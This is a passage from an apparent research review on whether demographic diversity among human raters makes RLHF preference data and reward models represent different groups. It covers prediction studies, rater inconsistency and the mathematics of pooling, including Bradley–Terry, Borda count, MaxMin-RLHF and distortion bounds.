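Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, asked whether people want a chatbot to sound human. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to the nervous speaker's choice between a blunt answer and a warm one. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to score how human-like each answer was, based on how much more likely it was to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". Greetings score high and computer code scores low. In PRISM, people preferred answers that were slightly less human-like than the ones they rejected.

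Cheng and colleagues checked whether this preference varied with race, gender, age or familiarity with language models, and found no statistically significant difference. They had wondered, for example, whether women might prefer warmer language. The result suggests that a developer could change the demographic mix of its raters considerably without changing how human those raters want a chatbot to sound. It is weaker evidence about comforting someone in distress, because PRISM's answers were limited to about 50 words and its participants mostly discussed other things.

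In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) asked 57 employees of one multinational company to choose between original answers and versions that a second model had rewritten to remove harmful content. The employees preferred the rewritten answer 66.8 percent of the time, and neither location, first language nor experience with AI had a significant overall effect.

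With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The odds of choosing the rewritten answer were 50 percent lower for the nine speakers of South Asian languages than for native English speakers. The odds were 30 percent lower for speakers of languages such as Spanish and Italian, and 20 percent lower for people working outside the US.

Language and location did matter on the questions about fairness. Participants chose the rewritten answer to these questions 88 percent of the time. The study reports that people whose first language was not English were 85 percent less likely to choose it. That figure must refer to odds, because a probability 85 percent lower would have pulled the overall figure far below 88 percent. For example, if 95 percent of native English speakers chose the rewritten answer, odds 85 percent lower would mean that 74 percent of the others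 did. The p-value was 0.0002, but it probably overstates the evidence, because each person supplied several answers and the study mentions no rater effects to account for this.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants compared answers from language models with answers from human therapists. Age, gender and education did not significantly predict their ratings, but having been in therapy did.

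### Does the subject matter explain the split?

Some of these studies found differences between groups and others didn't, possibly because raters differ by group only when the content concerns their group. This factor, salience, also helps explain when officials act for their group.

Much of the evidence suggests that differences between groups depend on what raters are asked to judge. Black and white raters split over a joke about lynching, while no group stood out in its taste for human-like tone. In Candello and colleagues' study, groups differed on fairness but not on whether an answer had kept its original meaning. In HUMAINE, 65 percent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, probably because everyday conversations about health, sport or cooking gave participants little to judge. Those ties left little room for groups to disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens,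 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also concludes that the effect of identity depends on the task. Demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

*Whose View of Safety?* provides the best test, because the researchers sorted the images into bias, violence and sexual content before the new pool rated them. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that the group would usually flag as unsafe but the others would pass. South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images in the bias category that others would have passed. White raters passed 17 that others would have flagged. Gen Z raters also caught more bias than older raters, though age made little difference for violence or sexual content.

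Even in that category, 24 to 28 images are only about 6 percent of the 450. The test also didn't match raters with images about their own group, so it can't show whether Black raters were reacting to bias against Black people or to bias in general. South Asian raters also flagged extra images in the violent and sexual categories, where their ethnicity had no obvious relevance.

The effect of age in HUMAINE is harder to explain by salience, because it was the largest effect even though few of the conversations can have been about being young or old. Habit is a more likely reason, since people who grew up with different technology may want different things from a chatbot. Salience therefore seems to explain many of the differences over harm and fairness, but not differences in general taste.

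As with the studies of officials, a proper test would determine salience in advance. Researchers would record which group each item concerns before comparing that group's ratings with everyone else's.

### Attitudes and experience

If demographic traits explain so little, something else must account for most of the stable differences between raters, and attitudes are the best candidate. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did, and other work linking political and racial attitudes to toxicity ratings.

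Sang and Stanton describe an experiment by Gina Roussos and John Dovidio in which judgments of hate speech depended on both the participant's prejudice and the target's race. When hate speech targeted Black people, participants with more anti-Black prejudice tended to defend it as free speech and were less likely to consider it a hate crime. Participants with little prejudice thought the speech deserved less protection when the target was Black than when the target was white. A racial quota for raters would not control for prejudice, just as a racial quota in a police force does not control for officers' political party.

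Raters' experience also affects their judgments, and it "does not always fall along demographic lines". *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), the source of that phrase, describes a project on violence among young people in gangs in Chicago. Community members and trained social work graduate students interpreted the same Twitter images very differently. Matching the students to the young people by race or age would not have given them the community's knowledge of local language and events. The therapy result is similar, because census categories don't record who has seen a therapist.

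In HUMAINE, however, political affiliation shifted rankings only slightly more than ethnicity and much less than age. This would be unsurprising if most people were asking about everyday topics such as recipes and football. It suggests that developers should choose which traits to recruit for according to the subject. Raters' views on race or free speech would probably be more useful than their ethnicity alone for judgments of hate speech. When raters are judging ordinary helpfulness, it may be best to balance age first.

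### Samples, scales and training

Nearly all these raters volunteered through online platforms, worked for a contractor or belonged to one company. Quotas don't make such people typical of their groups. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the PRISM data, notes that the sample is diverse but skews toward white, Western and English-speaking people. A farmer in rural Kenya who speaks no English could not have taken part. If online workers in different countries resemble each other more than their neighbours do, these studies understate the differences between countries.

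The more finely researchers divide a sample, the more often they will also find striking results that are weak evidence about any real community. In Homan and colleagues' analysis, members of one category were an estimated 2.6 times as likely as white raters to give a rating other than "safe". That category had seven people: four of Middle Eastern or North African origin, one who chose "other" and two who had declined to state their ethnicity.

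Groups may also use a rating scale differently. If members of one community rate every answer ten points lower than members of another, a regression will show a clear gap. But both communities will still prefer the same answer in any pair, and a reward model would learn the same preferences from either community's choices. Two groups can also have identical average ratings but favour different answers. Gaps in harm ratings therefore do not reliably show how groups' preferences differ. HUMAINE asked for direct comparisons, and Kirk and colleagues converted their slider ratings into wins and losses before ranking the models, so both studies' results are closer to the data developers train on.

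None of these studies compared groups by training a separate model on each group's ratings, as Ali and colleagues did. A gap that accounts for 1 percent of the variance might disappear in training, or it might add up over thousands of comparisons that all lean the same way.

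## Prediction and repeat-rating tests: how well a group label stands in for a person's values

A developer that recruits raters by demographic group is treating group membership as evidence of how a person will judge. Some researchers have tested whether group membership helps predict individual raters' judgments. Others have asked whether ratings reveal stable preferences, since raters sometimes contradict themselves.

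The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to raters in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. For example, white raters may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but that doesn't mean every white rater is more likely to do so.

Suppose that tastes in the plain-speaking community are less uniform than in the earlier example. Sixty percent of its members prefer blunt answers, compared with 40 percent of everyone else, and each person picks the answer that matches their taste 90 percent of the time. On any one comparison, 58 percent of the community and 42 percent of the others will pick the blunt answer. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would clearly show that the groups differ. But knowing a person's group helps only a little in guessing which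 answer they will pick, if they are equally likely to come from either group.

| What the guesser knows | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The person's group | 58% |
| One earlier choice by the same person | 82% |
| Both | 82% |

Knowing a rater's group as well as their earlier choice doesn't improve the prediction, because the group never changes the best guess. A member of the community who picked the warm answer last time will probably pick it again.

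The same numbers show why a small quota is risky. If a developer recruits three members of this community, there is about a 38 percent chance that most of them will pick the warm answer, even though the community leans the other way. That chance falls to about 21 percent with 25 members and about 5 percent with 101.

### Predicting one rater's judgments

In a 2023 experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues tried to predict how 5,002 Americans had judged online comments for toxicity. Their model had a separate component for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. They then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly shuffled the raters among the groups and retrained the model.

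The true groups were no more useful than the shuffled ones. On a measure where 100 is perfect, the model scored 62.23 for women without any groups, 62.25 with the true groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones. But the model already had examples of each person's ratings, as in the last row of the table above, so this result doesn't show how useful a group label is when nothing else is known about a rater.

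Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which people had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The combined data held 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 raters. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. They used the type of architecture developers use for reward models, so the results bear on what a reward model could learn from such data.

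The model received one of four inputs: the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with a number identifying the rater, or all of these. The researchers divided the data in two ways, testing the model either on new texts rated by people it had seen in training or on raters it had never seen. They repeated each setup 30 times to separate real gains from luck.

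| Added to the text | Familiar raters, new texts | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Small gain on every task | Negligible gain |
| Identifier | Much larger gain | Negligible gain |
| Both | About the same as the identifier alone | Negligible gain |

An identifier can't help with a new rater, because the model has no earlier ratings linked to that number. Demographics should have helped, because if the model had learned from the raters in its training data how, say, older women tend to judge politeness, it could have applied this to an older woman who wasn't among them.

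The identifier also helped the model predict the spread of ratings on texts that divided people, so the model had learned something about who disagreed with whom. It learned this from people's past ratings, without any information about their backgrounds.

### Rare profiles as disguised identifiers

Demographics seemed useful for familiar raters and useless for new ones because some combinations of traits are so rare that they identify one person. Among the 262 people who rated offensiveness, 17 were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his early thirties who had not finished high school. If he was a strict rater, the model could learn to predict strict ratings whenever it saw his description, but it would have learned about him, not about Black men or people who left school early. The description of the 17 women came with 17 different patterns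 of rating, so the model could learn only what they had in common.

To test this explanation, the researchers compared raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with raters who had the most common combinations. Adding demographics produced the largest gains for the unique raters and no consistent gain for the common ones. The researchers mention that people with unusual profiles may instead have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly. That could explain the larger gains, but it is hard to reconcile with the failure on new raters.

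This failure is limited evidence. In the safety task, the model learned from only 86 raters before it was tested on new ones, which is few for finding a weak pattern across four traits. The sentiment task had 1,036 raters and still showed no useful gain, though all of them were 50 or older. Every rater was American, and the profiles left out politics and religion. A smaller test with another model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results for raters it had already seen, but the researchers didn't test it on new ones.

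### Results that favour demographics

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same collection of online comments as Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) but reached a different conclusion. They predicted how offensive each person would find a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. Their demographic profiles were fuller and included race, political stance, the importance of religion and whether the person was a parent. Raters also answered a short survey about which kinds of site they used, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic posts, and whether they thought such posts were a problem.

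| Information given to the model | Average error, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and identifier | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey | 0.69 |

Rare profiles could account for much of this gain too, by identifying individual raters. Fewer than 9 percent of the full profiles belonged to more than one person, and the researchers split the data by comment rather than by rater, so the training data probably included ratings from most of the people in the test set. The identifier also singled people out, yet it made predictions worse. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model makes better use of a description in words than of an arbitrary number.

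Their tests of single traits fit this explanation. Race alone gave an error of 0.88, no better than the text alone, and every other single demographic trait did worse. The most useful single item was the rater's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, which lowered the error only slightly, to 0.87. The error fell to 0.79 when the model had the rater's race, that opinion and the kinds of social media they used. This combination is less likely to have worked by identifying individual raters, because an average of 31 raters shared each possible set of answers. But the number of raters per set varied enormously, so some raters may still have shared their answers with almost no one else. A test on new raters would show how much of the gain came from patterns that hold beyond the original raters.

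Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used the same comments to build a system that selects raters by group but predicts their ratings individually. A developer decides who should sit on a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws real raters from the dataset to fill those seats, predicts how each would rate a new comment and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median result. Two Black women on the same jury can therefore have different predicted ratings.

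Gordon's system had an average error of 0.62 for individual raters, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained only on combined ratings. Most of what it learned came from individuals. Fleisig and colleagues report that the system had an error of 0.81 with demographics but no identifiers, and 0.61 with both. Nobody tested the identifiers without the demographics, so it isn't clear whether demographics added anything once the system had the rater's identifier.

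When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, non-white raters' share of the seats was 2.9 times their share of the original dataset, and the juries reversed 14 percent of the system's classifications. This is evidence that the choice of raters affects decisions, but it doesn't show that the jurors were typical of their groups. Different raters with the same traits might have reversed different classifications.

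*Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) found that raters' gender, ethnicity and education helped predict how much they would disagree about a text. Predicting disagreement is easier than predicting one person's rating, because a model may learn that a mixed panel tends to split over a certain kind of joke without learning which members will object.

Another option is to group raters by how they rate instead of by demographics. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes models that cluster raters by how much they agree with each other. These models performed better than models trained on the majority's label and better than a separate model for each rater. A developer that wants a range of views could recruit from such clusters, but it would first have to collect some ratings from every candidate.

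### Real averages and exaggerated ones

Some developers might hope to avoid recruiting raters by telling a language model to rate as a member of a group would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness ratings that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled. It compared the range of ratings each model predicted for a group with the range that people from the group gave.

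When no group was mentioned, the models matched white and college-educated raters best. Naming any group improved the match for models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. For models with that training, the kind people normally use, naming a group improved the match with white raters and with men but worsened it with Black and Asian raters and with women. The match worsened most on the offensiveness task, and within that task it worsened most for Black women.

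The next table gives offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column shows how far each group's average rating was from the average of all raters, and the last column shows how far the instruction-trained models' ratings moved when the models were told to rate as that group.

| Group | Real difference | Models' shift |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
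| Asian raters | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models moved toward a stereotype. The figures for women are the clearest evidence, because women gave almost exactly average ratings while the models predicted they would take more offence. The evidence from Black raters is less clear. The models started out closest to white raters, whose ratings were 0.070 below those of Black raters, so the models' shift of 0.080 was close to the gap between the two groups. The shift still made the match worse, because the instruction-trained models generally moved further from human ratings on this task when their own ratings rose.

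The middle column also shows that group averages can differ even in data where group labels failed to predict individuals' ratings. The gap of 0.052 for Black raters is about a fifth of a step on the original five-point scale. A gap that small will seldom change which of the five ratings a model predicts for one person, but it still shows up in the averages of large groups, as in the earlier example of two overlapping groups.

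Recruiting many more Black raters would therefore move a pool's average rating of offensiveness in a predictable direction, by a small amount.

### Whether ratings express preferences

All of these tests assume that a rater has a view to predict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often don't have one. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. People answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Their answers also depend on wording. For example, they judge a treatment described as having a 90 percent survival rate differently from one described as having a 10 percent death rate.

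Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, which they illustrate with cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In each case, one person rated the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt more than once, and the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. There were 44 such pairs.

| Type | What the rating reflects | Example from PRISM | Pairs |
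|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a flaw in the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | 4 |
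| Genuine preference | A real attitude, even if not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | 1 |

One proposal is to discard non-attitudes, fix the task when it produces artifacts, treat constructed preferences with caution, and train on genuine preferences. These distinctions matter for representation because only a genuine preference clearly reflects a value that a group could want a model to adopt. A constructed preference partly reflects such a value, since the rater is at least weighing real considerations.

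The counts are a poor guide to how common each type is, because the researchers selected only pairs that conflicted. They also had to infer people's states of mind from the content. A good reply to "Hello" may have received a low score because PRISM's raters saw answers from several models side by side. Someone could have scored the reply 50 when another one was friendlier and 100 when it was the best of the four.

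The paper also reports that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20 percent) had conflicting scores. This figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because in about half of the 136 pairs the person had rated two different answers to the same prompt, and one answer may have been better.

PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, can be used to test whether wording changes a person's rating. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. A rater's two scores were within 15 points in 70.8 percent of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing its automatic shutdown. Three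 pairs are very few, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

A 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues provides better evidence of how often people contradict themselves. According to Xu and Jurgens, it found that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Some of the disagreement between raters must therefore come from individual raters' own inconsistency, which no demographic trait could predict. This helps explain why even models given each rater's identity made many mistakes.

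### What removing inconsistent raters does

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out PluriHarms' less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. They also report that it shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale, but that figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, 6.6 points.

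The verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters, which called a prompt harmful if most members rated it above 50. Panels of the more consistent raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters reversed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how the 18.6 percent relates to these two counts.

To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied across randomly chosen prompts. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within a theme as across random prompts. This measure also differs from a repeat rating.

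But someone can have a high ratio for good reasons. One rater might give 90 to a request for methods of self-harm and 10 to a question about how to keep a relative safe. Another might give 90 to both because the subject seems dangerous. The first rater would count as less consistent, despite applying a clear principle. If many raters who make this kind of distinction are also more permissive overall, removing them would make the pool stricter without making its ratings more genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

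### If groups differ in consistency or in what "helpful" means

Random answers reduce a group's influence. Suppose that 20 of the community's 25 raters prefer the blunt answer and five prefer the warm one, a lead of 15 votes. If each rater answers at random half the time, the expected count is 16.25 to 8.75, and the lead falls to 7.5. The developer would need 50 such raters to restore the 15-vote lead. A group might answer less consistently if its members are working in a second language or rating prompts about things they seldom think about. Its share of the pool would then overstate its influence. Dropping the inconsistent raters would remove the noise but also shrink the group's share.

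In PluriHarms, at least, this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem. Race, gender, age, education, income and politics explained little or none of the variation in consistency among 97 raters, though a sample of that size could miss modest differences. But the less consistent raters were more permissive about harm. A developer who removed them could therefore make the pool's values less permissive without noticing, because its demographic makeup would hardly change.

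Differences in how groups understand the question are harder to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same question twice won't reveal the difference.

In the nervous speaker example, members of the plain-speaking community might take "helpful" to mean "gives usable advice", while everyone else takes it to mean "makes the person feel better". The two groups would then pick different answers, even if they agreed about which answer is more practical, which is more comforting, and what a nervous person most needs. A model trained on their choices would learn a difference in how the groups use the word "helpful".

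If a question is ambiguous, the developer would have to ask narrower ones or interview raters about what they took the instruction to mean. Recruiting more members of the community wouldn't fix the problem. But people who hear "helpful" and think first of practical advice may do so because they value it more, so differences in interpretation can't always be separated from differences in values.

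## Mathematical analysis: what pooling does to a minority's judgments

Even if minority raters hold a distinct view, understand the question as everyone else does and rate consistently, the developer still pools their judgments with the majority's to train one model. The training equations determine how much influence the minority keeps.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. In this model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, or rewards, r_A and r_B:

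P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is a logistic function. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. In training, the developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If a fraction p of the choices favour A, the best-fitting gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). When 65 percent favour A, the gap is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62.

The gap is the same whether 65 of 100 raters always pick A or all 100 pick it 65 percent of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

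### From rewards to answers

In the reinforcement stage, the developer trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is

P(answer) = starting probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, builds its method on the same solution, so the results below apply to DPO too.

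If there are only two answers and the model starts out equally likely to give either, its odds of giving A rather than B become e^(gap/β). The gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so the model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With a β of 1, the model gives A as often as the raters picked it. With a β of 0.1, the model's odds are the raters' odds to the tenth power, so a modest lead among the raters becomes near certainty in the model.

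### A minority in exact proportion

In the nervous speaker example, let A be the warm answer and B the blunt one. Suppose the plain-speaking community makes up 20 percent of both the population and the pool. Its raters pick the blunt answer 95 percent of the time, and the other raters pick the warm one 80 percent of the time. Pooled support for the warm answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.65. With a β of 0.1, the model gives the warm answer about 99.8 percent of the time.

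If the developer had recruited nobody from the community, the blunt answer would have appeared about once in a million replies. With the community represented in exact proportion, it appears about once in 490, a difference few users would notice.

The result changes if the majority has a weaker preference, as in the table's second case, where it picks the warm answer only 60 percent of the time.

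| Majority picks A | Minority's share of pool | Pooled support for A | Reward gap | Model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 99.9999% |
| 80% | 20% | 65% | 0.62 | 99.8% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 60% | 10% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 86% |
| 60% | 20% | 49% | −0.04 | 40% |

When the majority is divided, raising the community's share of the pool from 10 to 20 percent cuts the warm answer from 86 to 40 percent of replies. At 20 percent, the model gives the blunt answer more often, even though the other four fifths of the raters lean towards the warm one, because the community's raters are much more consistent. The composition of a pool therefore matters most where the pool is nearly split. For the model to give both answers equally often, the community would need to be 18 percent of the pool if the majority is divided and 40 percent if it isn't.

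These figures assume that training reaches the exact solution. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that developers can stop training early, as OpenAI appears to do. This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the model toward a lopsided target. They call the extreme form of the effect "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

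### How many members a small pool contains

A developer who recruits raters at random may not get the right proportions of each group. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, the chance that a random pool of n people includes no one from that group is 0.95^n.

| Pool size | Expected members | Chance of none | Chance of one at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 74% |
| 40 | 2 | 13% | 40% |
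| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.04% |

InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. A random pool of that size would have about a one in eight chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Quotas prevent this, but only for the traits the developer tracks.

Chance affects larger groups too. In the divided majority case, a random pool of 40 would contain eight people from the community on average. With six, the model would give the warm answer 67 percent of the time, and with ten, 18 percent. About a third of random pools would include fewer than six or more than ten.

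*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) calculates how many judgments a sample needs to represent a population. The number grows with the model's flexibility, and halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many judgments. But Qiu assumes that each judgment comes from a new random draw of a person and an issue, and extra judgments from the same 40 people don't meet that assumption.

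### Why pooled rewards behave like a Borda count

When there are more than two answers, pooled training follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer from the set. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the learned rewards put answers in the same order as this rule. They proved this assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

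Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Training raises an answer's reward if the answer wins more often than the rewards predict, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. The rewards can stop changing only when every answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by reward must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

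Suppose raters also see a mixed answer that is kind but brief. Of 100 raters, 55 rank the warm answer first, the mixed one second and the blunt one last. The other 45 rank the mixed answer first, then the blunt one, then the warm one. The warm answer wins 55 percent of its comparisons. The mixed answer wins 45 percent against the warm one and all of them against the blunt one, which averages to 72.5 percent. The mixed answer therefore gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers the warm one.

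So pooling can favour a compromise that a minority likes. Halpern and colleagues add the usual criticism of Borda, that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, the rule instead ranks answers by how many of these votes they win, and the warm answer comes first.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 55 pretended to prefer the blunt answer to the mixed one, the mixed answer's average would fall to 45 percent and the warm answer would win. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that voters may be less tempted to misreport when they don't know how others will vote, and raters who work alone seldom know this.

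The choice of answers shown to raters also matters. Suppose the model being trained had written ten near-identical warm answers, one mixed answer and one blunt one. The mixed answer would face warm ones in most of its comparisons and lose 55 percent of those. A warm answer would then narrowly come first, even though no rater's opinion had changed.

A Borda count also does not account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. If the omission benefits each of 80 well-off students by 1 point and harms each of 20 poorer students by 10, the group is 120 points worse off.

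They also prove that pooled rewards rank answers by average benefit, as a developer would hope, if disagreement is random and has the same pattern for every answer. Disagreement between groups usually doesn't meet this condition, because it is concentrated on particular answers.

Real reward models also violate the assumption that every answer can have its own score, because they score all answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better.

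### One reward for groups that disagree

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measure how badly a pooled reward fits each group. They assume unlimited data and a reward that is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and they prove that

mismatch ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

The mismatch is the distance between the pooled reward's weights and the weights that would fit the group. η is the group's share of the pool, ε is how much its choices differ from other people's, and D is an upper limit on the size of the features. With two groups, ε is the difference between their probabilities of picking A, which is 0.75 in the confident-majority case. So ε(1 − η) is 0.6 for the community and 0.15 for the majority, which are the distances from the pooled 65 percent to the community's 5 percent and the majority's 80 percent.

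Chakraborty and colleagues call their main theorem an impossibility result. It shows that a model trained on the pooled reward falls short of one trained for the group alone, and that the shortfall is greater for small and distinctive groups. Recruiting more of a group's members reduces the shortfall, but it disappears only if the group fills the whole pool or agrees with the other raters.

They also tested the effect on reward models, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposite preferences. With equal numbers, the reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

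### How much average benefit can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether training satisfies people on average, leaving aside fairness between groups. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any model could deliver to the average benefit the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people might get half the average benefit that was possible.

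They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own values. The number k below sets how reliably raters pick the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty.) If each rater gives one judgment, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

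Without the penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number.

| k | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable. Raters waver most when two answers are worth nearly the same to them, so how often they waver shows how much they care which answer they get. If they always pick the better answer, their choices show only which one it is.

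The proof uses an example in which a small minority has a lot at stake. Let k be 5, and suppose one special answer has a value of 1 for about 5 percent of people and 0 for the rest. Every other answer has a value of 0.02 for the rest and 0 for the minority. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones balance, so raters split evenly on every pair. The special answer's average value is about 2.5 times that of any other, but it can't be identified from the records.

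With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can be much worse and can grow exponentially with k. This can happen when developers mostly compare answers with one that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the answers the starting model does give.

An alternative called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, but even that wouldn't help the plain-speaking community. Developers train the model so that no rival model's answers would beat its own more than half the time. In the case of the confident majority, the warm answer wins 65 percent of comparisons, so a model trained this way without a penalty would always give the warm answer.

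### Remedies in the same example

The next table shows the effect of four remedies in the case of the confident majority. The last two columns give the chance that a random member of each group would pick the model's answer.

| Method | Model gives A | Majority's match | Minority's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 99.8% | 80% | 5% |
| Reweighting to equal influence | 5% | 23% | 91% |
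| Separate rewards and models | Almost always to the majority, almost never to the minority | 80% | 95% |
| Maximising the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping the distribution of answers | 65% | 59% | 37% |

**Reweighting** counts some raters' judgments more than others', as Sana and colleagues did with their lottery weights. In this example, raising the community's share of the weight from 30 to 50 percent reduces how often the model gives the warm answer from 95 to 5 percent of the time. A developer could aim for 40 percent, where the model is evenly split, but the right weight would be different for every prompt. Reweighting also magnifies individual quirks. To give two raters in a pool of 40 a fifth of the influence, the developer would have to count each of them 4.75 times. Conitzer and colleagues point out that unequal weights conflict with the democratic norm that everyone's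 vote counts the same.

A separate reward for each group gives both what they want, but the developer has to know which group a user belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) provides a method that works even when groups overlap. The training data were simulated comparisons derived from people's ratings of four coffees. The method's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

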